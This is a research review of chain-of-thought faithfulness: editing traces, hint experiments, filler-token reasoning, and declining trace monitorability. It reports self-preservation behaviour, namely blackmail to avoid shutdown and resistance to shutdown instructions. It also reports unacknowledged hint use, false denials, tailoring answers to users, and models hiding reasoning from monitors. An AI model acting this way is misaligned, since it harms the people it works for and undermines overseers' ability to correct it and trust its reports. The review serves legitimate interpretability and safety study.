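A model may not use a fact inserted into its trace if the fact contradicts the question. In *Are Large Reasoning Models Interruptible?*, Wu, Miroyan and colleagues (2025) altered a condition in mathematics and programming problems, then inserted a correction partway through the model's reasoning. In one problem, a jury awarded scores from 0 to y, and the correction changed the range to 1 to y. The model's trace cited the 0 in the original problem and kept switching between the two ranges. Accuracy fell by up to 60% when corrections came late, even though the system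 prompt included an instruction to expect updates. When corrections came 30% of the way through the reasoning, this kind of doubt accounted for roughly 80% of the errors.

Wu and colleagues then added a short passage in the model's own voice, saying it had verified that the update came from the user. This solved the problem on two easier sets of mathematics questions, but only partly on competition mathematics and programming. Sending the correction as a new user message worked slightly less well than adding this passage, but better than inserting the correction alone.

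A new mileage in step 3 is less likely to cause such doubt, because it doesn't contradict the household's question. Adding "The user has confirmed this" would make the model even more likely to accept the figure, but it would also present the model's guess as a fact from the household. The test would then show what the model would advise if the household had given that mileage. Putting the mileage in a new prompt would show this more directly.

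Running both tests can help explain a weak result. Suppose that stating 10,000 km in the prompt left only 10 "electric" answers out of 100, but typing it into the trace left 60. The first result shows that the model can take account of a lower mileage, so the tester should check whether it rejected the typed figure or whether something earlier in the trace led it to keep choosing the electric car.

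### Blackmail and statements about survival

Macar and colleagues tested a stated premise in their blackmail scenario, where the model can use Kyle's affair to avoid being shut down. Some traces that lead to blackmail include statements such as "My survival takes precedence over other ethical considerations", which a reader could easily take as the reason for the threat.

The researchers took 20 traces that ended in blackmail from each of four models and drew 100 rollouts for every sentence. GPT-4.1-mini sorted the sentences by function and judged the responses. Statements about self-preservation had the lowest resilience of any sentence type, disappearing after about one to four rounds of resampling. These statements' counterfactual++ importance, which uses only rollouts where the content never returns, was about 0.001 to 0.003 nats.

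That is a very small effect. If the responses were evenly split between blackmail and no blackmail, 0.003 nats would be a shift of about four percentage points, and two sets of 100 responses often differ by that much by chance. Planning sentences, such as one proposing to email Kyle and make clear that his affair would come out, had more effect. Inserting extra statements about survival also left the blackmail rate almost unchanged, whether the researchers used resampled sentences or off-policy ones.

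A sentence can look like the main reason for a decision and still make almost no difference to it. Macar and colleagues suggest that the statements about survival are mostly post-hoc reasoning. But the experiment doesn't show that the coming shutdown had no effect on the decision. Even without any sentence about survival in the trace, the prompt still contains emails announcing the wipe and an instruction to consider what the situation means for the model's ability to pursue its goals. The plans can also include the aim of survival, as when the model proposes to expose the affair "unless he cancels the wipe". The aim may therefore have more than one source, so the emails and the plan still supply it when the explicit statement is gone.

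Macar and colleagues report finding no evidence of the effect they looked for. They say this doesn't settle whether current models act to preserve themselves, because their method measures only the text, which may not match what happens inside the model. They still consider the result informative, since a model reasoning about a complex situation often has to write down its goals to use them.

Researchers can test the aim itself by changing the situation in the prompt. Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* did this for a scenario in which a shutdown interrupts a series of mathematics problems. The prompt told Gemini 2.5 Pro to allow the shutdown, but the model did so immediately in only 84% of 1,000 runs. In the other runs, it wrote in its trace that it needed to finish the main task or at least save its progress. This suggested that the model assumed the mathematics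 might take priority.

When the researchers stated in the prompt that the shutdown took priority, Gemini complied every time, even when they added that the model would be wiped and replaced. The revised prompt also made clearer which command the model should run, which may account for some of the improvement. A reader of the post also objected that an explicit order can override a reason for resisting shutdown without showing that the reason was absent. In another version, the shutdown came after the mathematics was finished, and Gemini again complied every time. This is better evidence that the unfinished task caused the resistance, because the shutdown no longer conflicted with finishing the task.

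Google DeepMind doesn't rule out a mild preference for self-preservation. Clearer instructions have also not always worked so well. *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs* covers 13 models and more than 100,000 trials. Resistance varied with how clear the instruction was and, surprisingly, was more common when the instruction was in the system prompt than in the user's message. *SurvAIval* (2026) reports that clearer instructions reduce such behaviour only partly, if at all. It counts any attempt to prevent or delay shutdown as self-preservation, whatever the reason, so a high rate alone wouldn't show which assumption led to the behaviour.

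### Which remarks affect a hiring decision

In the hiring task from Macar and colleagues, Qwen3-8B decided whether to interview candidates for a mid-level IT job. The researchers picked eight résumés on which its answers varied; on average, it said "yes" 46% of the time. They then estimated how much the "yes" rate changed after each kind of sentence. These examples come from their lists of the strongest effects for each résumé.

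| Sentence in the trace | Change in "yes" rate (percentage points) | Résumés |
|---|---|---|
| "But the question is whether he should be interviewed" (or similar) | +1.2 to +7.5 | 8 |
| "So maybe he's overqualified" | +1.0 to +1.3 | 4 |
| "But the job is mid-level" | −0.4 to −1.5 | 4 |
| "So maybe he's too senior" | −2.7 | 1 |
| "He's bilingual in English and Spanish" | −5.9 | 1 |
| "Okay, let's see" | −1.6 to +2.0 | 3 |

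The reminder that the decision is only about an interview had the most consistent effect. The researchers think the model then applies a lower standard than it would for a job offer. A reader looking for assumptions could easily overlook this sentence because it isn't about the candidate.

Macar and colleagues report that descriptions of a candidate as overqualified were among the most common sentences that strongly favoured "no". Their figures for "too senior" fit this, but "So maybe he's overqualified" slightly raised the "yes" rate in four résumés. The method compares a sentence with what else the model might have written there, so if the model has already written that the candidate is senior, "maybe he's overqualified" could be milder than the alternatives. Effects this small could also be chance, since even "Okay, let's see" appears to move decisions by one or two points in either direction.

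Counting which sentences accompany which decision would be a misleading way to measure the sentences' effects. When a trace contains "Therefore, the answer is no", the decision is "no" 99% of the time, but the sentence itself has almost no effect because the earlier text has already determined the decision.

The researchers also compared versions of each résumé that differed only in the candidate's name, which suggested either a Black woman or a White man. Traces in such tests almost never mention ethnicity or gender. Sentences that favoured an interview tended to appear more often for the Black woman, although the correlation was weak (0.25). The researchers then used a regression to estimate that, on average, 77.5% of the gap in decisions came through differences in which kinds of sentence appeared.

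This suggests that the name affected which considerations came up, and that those considerations then affected the decision, much as a hint can shift the answer to an exam question without appearing in the trace. The household's remark about liking electric cars could work the same way, by making the model more likely to assume a high mileage.

The 77.5% is weaker evidence than the resampling results because it comes from a regression on finished traces. The effect through the sentences was statistically significant for only five of the eight résumés. Such a regression can't distinguish a sentence that influenced the decision from one that followed from it. If the regression included "Therefore, the answer is no", that sentence could seem to explain most of the gap. The study also covers just one small model and eight résumés, which were chosen because the model's answers varied.

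Editing a trace can show that a remark about seniority lowered a candidate's chances. Learning why the remark appeared more often for one candidate than another requires changing the name in the prompt.

The two kinds of edit measure different effects, so their results can seem to contradict each other. In Arcuschin and colleagues' experiment, adding Spanish ability to a résumé made QwQ-32B more likely to offer an interview. In the table above, a different model, Qwen3-8B, was less likely to offer one when the trace mentioned the candidate's Spanish. That candidate spoke Spanish in every rollout, so the drop of 5.9 points measures the effect of mentioning the language, not of speaking it.

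## Influences that the trace does not mention

If the household's remark about liking electric cars led the model to assume a high mileage, editing the mileage would not reveal that the remark had influenced it. To find out how often traces leave out such influences, researchers add one deliberately and check whether the trace mentions it.

### The hint experiment

Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, traces the method to Turpin, Michael and colleagues. In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), they found that cues such as a suggested answer swayed models without appearing in their reasoning. Young's own version has four stages:

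1. Ask a model a multiple-choice question and record its answer.
2. Ask again with a hint that points to a wrong option, such as a sentence saying that a Stanford professor believes the answer is C.
3. Keep the cases where the answer changes to the hinted option.
4. Count how many of the traces in those cases acknowledge the hint.

Hao and colleagues planted thoughts in the trace itself, but here the hint is in the question and the model writes the whole trace.

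Young describes such a test by Chen, Benton and colleagues, reported in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hints that changed its answer only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time. Young tested 12 open reasoning models on 498 questions and found higher rates, from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Larger models did not clearly acknowledge hints more often.

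Both studies tested DeepSeek-R1, and its acknowledgment rate in Young's was 75%. Young suggests that the hints in the newer study were more explicit, that the model may have changed, and that the newer test accepted more kinds of acknowledgment. A rate from one study is therefore weak evidence of how the same model would do with other hints.

The scoring method also matters, and Young used two. In the first, Claude Sonnet 4 judged whether the trace relied on the hint to reach its answer. In the second, software accepted any trace that contained certain keywords and passed the rest to three other models.

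| What the hint says | Acknowledged, by Claude's judgment | Acknowledged, by keywords and other models |
|---|---|---|
| The model gave this answer before | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A professor believes this answer | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| The question's metadata lists this answer | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| Someone took this answer from the key without permission | 79.4% | 88.4% |

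Nearly all the traces seem to have mentioned the professor, but only about half gave the professor's opinion as a reason for the answer. A reader of the other half would at least know that the model had noticed the hint.

Some of the remaining traces may not mention the hint because it did not influence the answer. Young ran each version of a question once, with random sampling turned off. A model that rates two options almost equally might switch between them after almost any change to the wording, so the switch may not be due to what the hint said.

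People who see only the final reply learn much less. A keyword search found the hint in about 87.5% of traces but only 28.6% of replies. GPT-OSS-120B mentioned it in 93% of its traces and none of its replies.

Asking the model directly may not help, since Walden (2026) found that models may deny having used a hint. A false denial is more misleading than an omission, though neither proves concealment.

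### Cues from tools

A model that works as an agent also reads emails, documents and search results, and any of these can influence it. *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues* (Gema, Rajani and colleagues, 2026) tests 15 open models, including the recent DeepSeek V4 Pro and Kimi K2.6. Its cues reveal what the user prefers rather than which answer is correct. In one scenario, a county board is voting on whether to resettle Afghan refugees, and the cue shows whether the user is liberal or conservative.

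The researchers put the same text either in the user's message or in the result of a prefilled tool call. The text was either a summary of the user's views or raw material, such as emails, from which the model had to infer them. When an answer matched the user's preference, another model checked whether the trace included an explicit decision to fit the answer to that preference, which is a stricter test than checking whether the trace mentions the cue.

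All 15 models stated such a decision less often when the cue came from a tool than when it came from the user. The gap ranged from 8 percentage points for GLM 5.2 to 77 for OLMo 3.1-32B. All 15 also stated it less often when they had to infer the preference from raw material.

Coincidence may explain part of the gap. Each scenario appears with two opposing preferences, so a model that ignored the cue and always took the same side would match the user's preference half the time. Overall, 43% to 58% of answers matched, depending on the type of cue, with the lowest rate for raw material from tools. Gema and colleagues kept only cases where the model took no firm position without a cue, which reduced the problem but could not eliminate it. OLMo's answers seldom matched cues from tools, so its 77-point gap is especially hard to interpret.

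Instructing models to name the source of any relevant information did not reliably help. The researchers measured how often an answer matched the preference without the trace stating a decision to match it. The instruction narrowed the gap in this rate between tool cues and user cues on seven models and widened it on four. On four of the seven, the gap narrowed mainly because the models became less open about user cues.

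The household's remark could reach a model in the same way, for example in an email to a friend that the model opens while looking up the household budget. The household might not know that the model had read the remark, so they would not think to test its influence.

### Contradictory answers without a hint

A trace can also omit influences that nobody planted. In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025) asked models pairs of questions such as "Is X larger than Y?" and "Is Y larger than X?" A consistent model should say yes to one and no to the other.

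One pair of questions compared how far south the Ajay River in India and the Salar de Arizaro, a salt flat in Argentina, are. When asked whether the river is south of the salt flat, Gemini 2.5 Flash correctly said no in 198 of 200 runs. In the paper's example, it based this answer on which hemispheres the two places are in. When asked whether the salt flat is south of the river, it wrongly said no in 126 of 200 runs. In the example of this error, it argued that "south of" has no real meaning for places on different continents. Each trace sounds reasonable alone, but neither mentions that the model tends to say no.

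The researchers tested 4,834 question pairs, with ten answers per question. They counted a pair as unfaithful if the model was right far more often on one version than on the other and its mistakes matched a general bias towards yes or no on that type of question. The unfaithful rate was 13.5% for GPT-4o-mini, 0.37% for DeepSeek-R1 and 0.04% (two pairs) for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended thinking. The highest rates came from models that were not trained to reason at length.

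The wording of a question might also change which facts a model recalls. In about half of the unfaithful pairs, the only inconsistency was in the facts, such as two release dates for the same film. The model might have bent the facts to fit its answer or simply remembered them differently. In another 18%, the facts stayed the same and only the argument changed, which faulty recall can't explain. (Both figures are medians across models.)

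### Settled in advance or nudged along the way

An influence that the trace leaves out, such as a hint, could affect the answer in two ways. The model may settle on an answer early and then write a justification for it, which is post-hoc reasoning. Or it may reason its way to an answer while the hint biases many small choices, such as which fact to recall or whether to check a step.

This difference affects what an edit to the trace would do. If the household's remark had already decided the advice, a model given a mileage of 10,000 km might bring up comfort or noise and still recommend the electric car. If the remark only made the model more likely to assume a high mileage, the same edit would reverse the advice.

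Probes, which predict something about a model from its internal activity, provide some evidence for an early decision. In *Therefore I am. I Think*, Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026) used them to predict whether a model would call a tool, in some cases before it had written any reasoning. When they pushed the activity in the direction linked to the opposite decision, the behaviour flipped in 7% to 79% of examples, depending on the model and the test. The model then often justified the new decision in its trace instead of resisting it.

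Mirtaheri and Belkin (2026), in *Catching rationalization in the act*, used probes in a hint experiment with three small models, looking only at traces that did not mention the hint. A probe applied before the reasoning began predicted switches to the hinted answer about as well as GPT-5 nano did after reading the entire trace.

Such a prediction doesn't show that the answer is settled, because the probe may only detect that the model is unsure and therefore easy to sway. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) argues that probes like these pick up concepts that make an answer more likely, such as plausibility, rather than a representation of the answer itself. In the one reasoning model it covers, probes predicted the answer with some success, but changing the model's internal activity seldom changed the answer.

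### Moving a hinted trace to an unhinted question

Macar and colleagues tested how a hint influences a model's answer through the text of its trace. They gave R1-Distill-Qwen-14B exam questions with and without a hint that a professor favoured a particular wrong answer, and sampled 100 answers to each version. On 40 questions, the hint made the wrong answer at least ten percentage points more common. For each of these questions, they chose one trace that ended in the hinted answer without mentioning the hint.

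They then removed the hint from the question, kept the first i sentences of the trace, and had the model continue from there 100 times. This estimates

f(i) = P(hinted answer | question without the hint, S₁, …, Sᵢ)

where S₁, …, Sᵢ are the sentences they kept. At i = 0 there is no transplanted text, so f(0) is how often the model gives that answer without any hint. As i increases, the model sees more text written under the hint's influence, but never the hint itself.

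The value of f(i) usually rose gradually over the whole trace. The hint had influenced many sentences, each of which made the wrong answer a little more likely. A single decisive sentence should have made f(i) jump, and the model should not have followed obviously illogical reasoning once the hint was gone. The word "Wait", which often marks a change of course, was also 30% less common in hinted traces.

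Macar and colleagues call this "nudged reasoning" and favour it over the explanation that the model decides on its answer first. But their result fits both explanations. If a model had already chosen B and then written a case for it, that case would also become more persuasive with each sentence, and the model would be unlikely to write "Wait". The experiment does show that the hint acts at least partly through the written reasoning, which still makes the hinted answer more likely after the hint is removed.

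### Telling the two apart

The reverse transplant would be a better test. The researcher would keep the hint in the question but supply most of a trace that the model wrote without the hint and that leads towards a different answer. If the model settles on the hinted answer when it reads the question, it should return to that answer despite the trace. If the hint instead works by biasing individual steps, few steps remain for it to bias, so the model should mostly follow the trace.

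Repeated sampling can also help show whether a model decided on its answer before writing the trace. Before the model writes its first token, its internal activity is the same in every rollout from the same prompt. If only 50 of 100 rollouts end in the hinted answer, the prompt can't have settled the answer, and random choices made during writing must have decided it. If 99 of 100 do, an early decision becomes more plausible. Mirtaheri and Belkin always took the most probable token, so each prompt had only one outcome and their results can't distinguish these cases.

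Another approach is to follow the answer through the trace. If the first explanation is right, the answer should be detectable early and stay the same, whereas if the second is right, it should form gradually. Mirtaheri and Belkin could detect the hinted option at the start and end of the trace, but barely at all in the middle. This may not be evidence against a fixed early decision, because their probes read the activity at only one token at a time. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) found that simple probes of single tokens were also close to chance at predicting the final answer, while probes that combined many tokens worked. Information about the hinted option may therefore have been present in the middle of the trace, spread over several tokens.

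With their better probes, Boppana and colleagues found that the pattern depended on the question. On general exam questions, which mostly require recall, the probes could often detect the final answers of DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS-120B almost from the start, long before the text revealed them. On graduate-level science questions, DeepSeek-R1's answer became clearer at about the same pace in the probes and in the text. GPT-OSS-120B's text still lagged behind the probes, though less than on the easier questions. Passages where a model changed course appeared almost only in responses where the probes also showed a large shift, so those passages probably reflected real uncertainty.

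These questions had no hints, so they are only indirect evidence of how a hint works. They suggest that both explanations can be right, with early decisions more common on easy questions and gradual ones on hard questions. The car question takes several steps of arithmetic, but a model could also already have an opinion about electric cars, so it is hard to guess in advance whether the model would decide early or gradually.

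### How a suggestion acts inside the model

In *Interpreting Model Reasoning Through Behavioral Counterfactuals*, Im, Oldfield and colleagues (2026) looked for where inside a model a suggestion that the trace doesn't mention has its effect. They gave two small open models, from the Gemma and DeepSeek families, real accounts of moral conflicts and asked whether the author of each account was in the wrong. In half the prompts, the user added, "I think the author is in the wrong but curious what you think."

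The suggestion lowered accuracy from 76.2% to 72.6% for Gemma and from 72.3% to 62.5% for DeepSeek. A search of 500 responses from each model for words such as "suggested", followed by a manual check, found only 4 from Gemma and 113 from DeepSeek that acknowledged the suggestion. The search may have missed some acknowledgments that used other words.

Two sampled responses differ in many ways by chance, so Im and colleagues kept the response fixed. They ran the same finished text through the model twice, once after the prompt with the suggestion and once after the prompt without it. At each token, they compared the model's next-token probabilities between the two runs. Only the suggestion had changed, so any difference had to come from it.

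They then trained a small additional network to adjust the model's activity at a layer near the middle, so that its predictions under one prompt would resemble those under the other. They scored the result as

recovery = 1 − L / D

where D is the average KL divergence between the two sets of predictions before the adjustment, and L is what remains afterwards. A recovery of 100% would mean that the adjustment fully reproduced the effect of adding or removing the suggestion. For DeepSeek, it reached 47.8%.

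Few of the adjustments that contributed most were at words about the author's behaviour. In Gemma, many were at indents, line breaks and formatting marks. In DeepSeek, many were at punctuation and at words that also appear in the question, such as "author" and "wrong".

A space looks the same to a reader whether or not the prompt contains the suggestion, but the model's activity at that space also reflects the text before it. Later tokens can draw on that activity through attention. The same is true of the question "Is the author in the wrong?", which directly follows the suggestion in the prompt.

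The trained network might have found a route that the model doesn't normally use, so the researchers also tested the model without that network. They copied the activity at the suspected places from a run with one prompt into a run with the other.

| Where they copied the activity | Gemma, recovery | DeepSeek, recovery |
|---|---|---|
| The best single group of places | 11.4% (spaces and line breaks) | 11.3% (the question) |
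| The question and the filler in the response | 16.2% | 19.3% |

Copying the activity at the same number of randomly chosen tokens recovered less, by a factor of 2.3 to 8.1, so the question, spaces and punctuation carry some of the influence. Im and colleagues call it a substantial part, but more than 80% of the difference remained, and some of that may pass through ordinary words. The percentages measure changes in the predicted text, not the share of changed verdicts that these places explain.

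The changes in wording were often small. One author had complained about a delayed flight in front of the flight attendants. In Gemma's response, an adjustment at a single indent that imitated removing the suggestion made the model more likely to write about the attendants' poor "behavior" than their "service". It also became more likely to say the author felt "unfairly" treated than "dismissed". These examples fit the idea of a nudge, since a few such choices could make the author look more or less to blame. But the paper shows only the largest shifts, and the study covers only one suggestion and one kind of question.

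### Work done over meaningless text

Recent models can use text that has no content. In *Reading Between the Dots*, Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks (2026) put dots, numbers in order or letters of the alphabet between a question and the model's answer. On small systems of equations, this raised accuracy from 31% to 61% for DeepSeek V3 and from 18% to 36% for Kimi K2, though neither model wrote any reasoning. In 2023, Lanham and colleagues had replaced traces with dots and found no improvement in accuracy, which suggested that models made no use of such text.

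The researchers could also read some of the hidden work. Some questions required adding two numbers, such as the atomic numbers of tungsten and carbon (74 + 6 = 80). The researchers translated the model's activity at each dot into the number it most resembled. The first number tended to appear at the early dots and the second at later ones. When the model answered correctly, the sum appeared just before the answer. When it answered incorrectly, both numbers usually appeared but the sum did not.

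To check that the model used this activity, Brauer and colleagues copied it from the dots in one system of equations to the dots in a second system with different values. The second system's answer changed in about 35% of cases, so the dots mattered, but it became the first system's answer in only 6% of cases.

The benefit of filler varies a lot across models. In *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought*, Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda (2026) tested 13 models with the numbers from 1 to 100 as filler. Claude Opus 4.5 improved from 46% to 57% on nested arithmetic and from 72% to 82% on four-digit multiplication, while GLM-5 did not clearly improve on either. Claude Opus 4.6 gained 30 points on arithmetic, but this result is less certain because the researchers could not prefill the model's output, which may have affected which responses they could count.

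Extra work on the question may not explain every gain from filler. In one multiplication test with Qwen3-235B, filler helped even when the researchers stopped the model from using the question or any other earlier text while it processed the filler.

Filler can also help a model do something without explaining it in its output. Baherwani and colleagues told Claude Opus 4.5 to solve multiplication problems but to reply "N/A" whenever the product was odd. With filler, it correctly replied "N/A" for 44.5% of odd products, up from 33.5% without filler, and its accuracy on the other problems did not fall. Its output contained nothing about odd or even numbers.

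These results don't contradict the 2023 finding, which came from an older model and different tasks. Lanham and colleagues used standard multiple-choice questions, while the newer studies chose problems with clear intermediate values and gave the models solved examples that also contained filler. The newer results also don't show that models do hidden arithmetic at the spaces in an ordinary trace. Im and colleagues looked at ordinary responses, but they found the effect of a suggestion, not a calculation.

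### How much of an influence an edit can reach

The household can estimate how much of its remark's influence passes through the assumed mileage by changing the question and the trace separately. In an invented example, the model assumes 15,000 km when the question includes the remark and 10,000 km when it does not. The household cuts each trace after step 3 and draws 100 rollouts from each of the four combinations of question and trace.

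| "Electric" answers out of 100 | Step 3 says 15,000 km | Step 3 says 10,000 km |
|---|---|---|
| Question includes the remark | 90 | 30 |
| Question leaves it out | 80 | 10 |

The remark raises the number of electric car recommendations from 10 to 90, a total effect of 80 points. If the household removes the remark but keeps the mileage that it led to, the model still recommends the electric car 80 times. So 70 of the 80 points depend on step 3, where the household can edit the mileage, and the other 10 do not.

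Someone who edited only the trace would see only the top row, where the rate falls from 90 to 30. They would not learn that the remark still caused 20 of the remaining 30 recommendations.

Those 20 may come from later steps, which the model writes while it can still read the remark. To test whether the remark also affects the answer directly, rather than through the wording of the trace, the household would have to keep a complete trace fixed, ask only for the answer, and compare the results with and without the remark. If the results still differed, no rewording of that trace would remove the remark's influence. Deleting a space or a line break wouldn't remove it either, because the model can read the remark in the question again when it writes the next token. The household would have to delete the remark itself or the email that contained it.

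Training may give the model a tendency to answer no. The household can't test for this by deleting a sentence, because no sentence in the trace or the question expresses it. But they can ask separately whether the electric car is the better buy and whether the petrol car is. If both answers are no, and the cars don't come out equal in either trace, the figures in the traces don't fully explain the model's advice.

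## Which traces can be edited, and how informative they remain as models improve

To run the four combinations of question and trace, the household needs the raw trace and a way to make the model continue from an edited copy. Open-weight models allow both, because their developers publish the trained parameters for others to run. Most experiments on edited traces therefore used DeepSeek-R1, the Qwen models or GPT-OSS. OpenAI and Google publish some open-weight models (GPT-OSS and Gemma), but they and Anthropic offer their strongest models only through apps and an API, which lets other software send requests to a model.

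### What closed models show and accept

According to Anthropic's developer documentation, users never see Claude's raw trace. The API returns a summary, and on many models even that is omitted by default. Amazon's cloud service, AWS, also offers Claude, and its *Thinking encryption* explains that the full trace is returned encrypted in a separate field, which is also used to verify that Claude generated the trace. A customer therefore has a copy of the trace but can't read it, and rewriting the summary wouldn't change the encrypted text.

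The customer's software sends this encrypted block back with each new message so that Claude can see its earlier reasoning. On newer models, the API checks whether the system prompt, the tools or any message before the block has changed, and Anthropic warns that a change causes an error. According to Anthropic's *Release notes*, the check applies to every account for Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2. For Opus 5.5, the error is the default only for accounts created since 31 August 2026, according to Anthropic's *What’s new in Claude Opus 5.5*. Customers can have the API drop the affected blocks instead, but then Claude no longer sees that reasoning.

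The check prevents users from reusing a trace written for a question with a hint after they remove the hint. If the household deleted its remark about liking electric cars and sent back the reasoning that followed, the API would either reject the request or discard the reasoning.

Researchers planted arguments in Claude Opus 4.5 by prefilling the start of its visible reply. Agno's *Run Claude 4.6+ reliably across Anthropic, Bedrock, Vertex AI, and LiteLLM* (2026), a notice from a company that makes software for building AI agents, reports that Claude 4.6 and later models don't support prefilling, so this workaround is no longer available.

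Other developers have similar restrictions. Napa and colleagues report that, as of May 2026, the APIs of proprietary frontier models did not support prefilling the trace. That category would ordinarily include the leading models from OpenAI and Google. *CoT-Proxy* (Kopiczko, Blankevoort and Asano, 2026) reports that the traces of the strongest closed models are hidden behind an API, and that the API for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna returns summaries of the reasoning.

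### Why editing a summary is a different experiment

The model reads the raw trace before it answers, not the summary, which is a separate text about that trace.

A summary also leaves things out. It might shorten the car trace to "I compared the price difference with five years of savings", which omits the stated mileage. A reader who has only the summary can't tell whether the trace stated its mileage assumption.

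The household could paste an edited summary into a new prompt and ask the model to continue from it. The model would then read the summary as text from the user and write a new hidden trace before answering. If it still recommended the electric car, the household could not check whether the model had used, rejected or ignored the 10,000 km figure in the new trace. If the advice changed, the household would learn that the model responds to a lower mileage, but it could have learned this more simply by stating the mileage in its question. Pasting in a complete edited trace has the same problem, because the model can still reason again before it answers.

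Summaries can still carry useful information about the reasoning. Kopiczko and colleagues trained a small open model, Qwen3-4B, to imitate a stronger one on multi-step tasks in simulated apps. Training on the stronger model's actions alone raised Qwen3-4B's success rate from 7% to 18%, and adding short summaries of the stronger model's reasoning raised it to 35%. The summaries therefore contained information that the actions did not, though they may not have listed every premise.

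Researchers could use the same technique to train an open copy of a closed model, then edit the copy's trace. Kopiczko and colleagues found that the trained model acted like its teacher but reasoned in its own style. Edits to its trace would show what the copy's conclusions depended on, but the teacher might reach the same conclusions from other premises.

### Solving harder problems without writing

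Even a raw trace is less useful if the model doesn't need it. In 2023, Lanham and colleagues found that larger models relied less on their traces. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (November 2026) examines how different stages of development affect a model's ability to solve problems without a written trace and its ability to control what the trace contains. OpenAI uses these abilities as proxies for monitorability, which is how well an observer can identify particular aspects of a model's actions, such as whether they will cause harm.

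The ability to work without a trace improved as pretraining improved. Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. Perplexity measures how well it does this on N tokens of text:

perplexity = exp(−(1/N) × Σᵢ ln p(tokenᵢ | all earlier tokens))

A model that gave every correct token a probability of 1/10 would have a perplexity of 10, as if it were choosing among ten equally likely tokens. Lower perplexity means better prediction. OpenAI found that models with lower perplexity after pretraining were better at reasoning without a trace. One plausible reason is that ordinary text often gives a result without the working, so to predict the result well, a model has to compute it without writing out the steps.

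draganover (2026), in *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, a post on the forum LessWrong, collects further evidence for this link and argues that improving perplexity reliably improves unwritten reasoning. A strong correlation can't establish that alone, since developers usually lower perplexity with more computation and better data, and either might improve unwritten reasoning by another route. For someone editing traces the distinction hardly matters, because both abilities improve together in newer models.

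OpenAI also found that some changes to a model's architecture improve its unwritten reasoning. Looping may be one of these changes. It sends each token through the same layers several times, which lets the model carry out more steps that each depend on the last before it must write a token. According to draganover, GPT-6 Astra, a recent OpenAI model, reportedly uses looping.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models before release, reached a similar conclusion in December. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reports that many of the properties that make models monitorable are weakening, some faster than the institute expected. For example, according to a news report on the findings, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems without writing out any working that were estimated to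 take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The limit for models tested earlier was problems estimated to take the student about six minutes.

The arithmetic in the car trace takes a person a minute or two, so even some of the earlier models could probably have done it without writing. But a model that can multiply without writing may still take the mileage from its own trace. OpenAI calls its two measures imperfect proxies, and one reason for caution is that they measure what a model can do without its trace, not what it does when it has one. Editing the trace and re-running the model tests directly how it uses the trace, but for a closed model only the developer, or someone with special access, can do this.

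OpenAI nevertheless expects models to become harder to monitor through their traces as they become more intelligent, and its tests of GPT-6 Astra are consistent with this. The model's system card, the document OpenAI published about its testing, reports that Astra's traces contain less incriminating information about misbehaviour than those of earlier models (quoted in *Astra is hard to monitor*). *Astra appears to think without showing its work* (Constantin, 2026) notes that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, co-wrote the 2025 paper by Korbak and colleagues that asked developers to measure and report such changes.

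These tests measure whether a trace reveals misbehaviour, which is a narrower question than whether it reveals assumptions. A model could state a plan to cheat in one trace and still leave out the premise behind a piece of ordinary advice in another.

### Control over what the trace contains

OpenAI's other proxy, controllability, matters because a model that can choose what its trace contains could use a premise without writing it down. In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* reported reassuring results. Its test has more than 13,000 tasks, each combining a standard problem with an instruction about the trace, such as to avoid a keyword or use only lowercase letters. Across 13 reasoning models, the frontier models followed these instructions between 0.1% and 15.4% of the time.

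*Reasoning Models Struggle to Control their Chains of Thought* found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 complied only 5% of the time with instructions such as to reason about a genetics problem without the word "chromosome". Models often noted in their traces that they were breaking the instruction, then kept breaking it. Telling models they were being monitored raised compliance only slightly. Larger models did somewhat better, but control declined when models reasoned for longer. Control also fell more than tenfold in one small open model during reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards for good results.

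OpenAI acknowledged that the test uses instruction-following only as a proxy for whether a model with harmful aims of its own could hide them. The test is also an imperfect guide to hidden assumptions, because a model that can't avoid the word "chromosome" on request may still omit a premise without being told to or trying to, as often happens in hint experiments.

Later results are less reassuring. In April, the nonprofit evaluator METR (2026) found that fine-tuning, a round of further training, increased controllability by 5.9% on average, or 5.0% when it excluded an instruction type that closely resembled one in a related test. In October, Cheng pointed out in a series of forum comments (*Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, 2026) that Gemini 3.1 Pro had more control over its trace than any current model. Nobody had noticed when it was released because OpenAI's test did not yet exist. The low scores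 in March may therefore not have held for every leading model of the time.

OpenAI's November study found that reinforcement learning can increase control, as can training on text written by other models. In March, reinforcement learning had appeared to reduce control, but that trend came from a single seven-billion-parameter model trained on mathematics, so it may never have been a good guide to larger models with more varied training. 凤凰网科技's account of the UK institute's tests also describes recent models as better than earlier ones at leaving specified content out of their reasoning. They still struggled to do this over tens of thousands of words, and the tests covered only cases where someone had told them to leave the content out.

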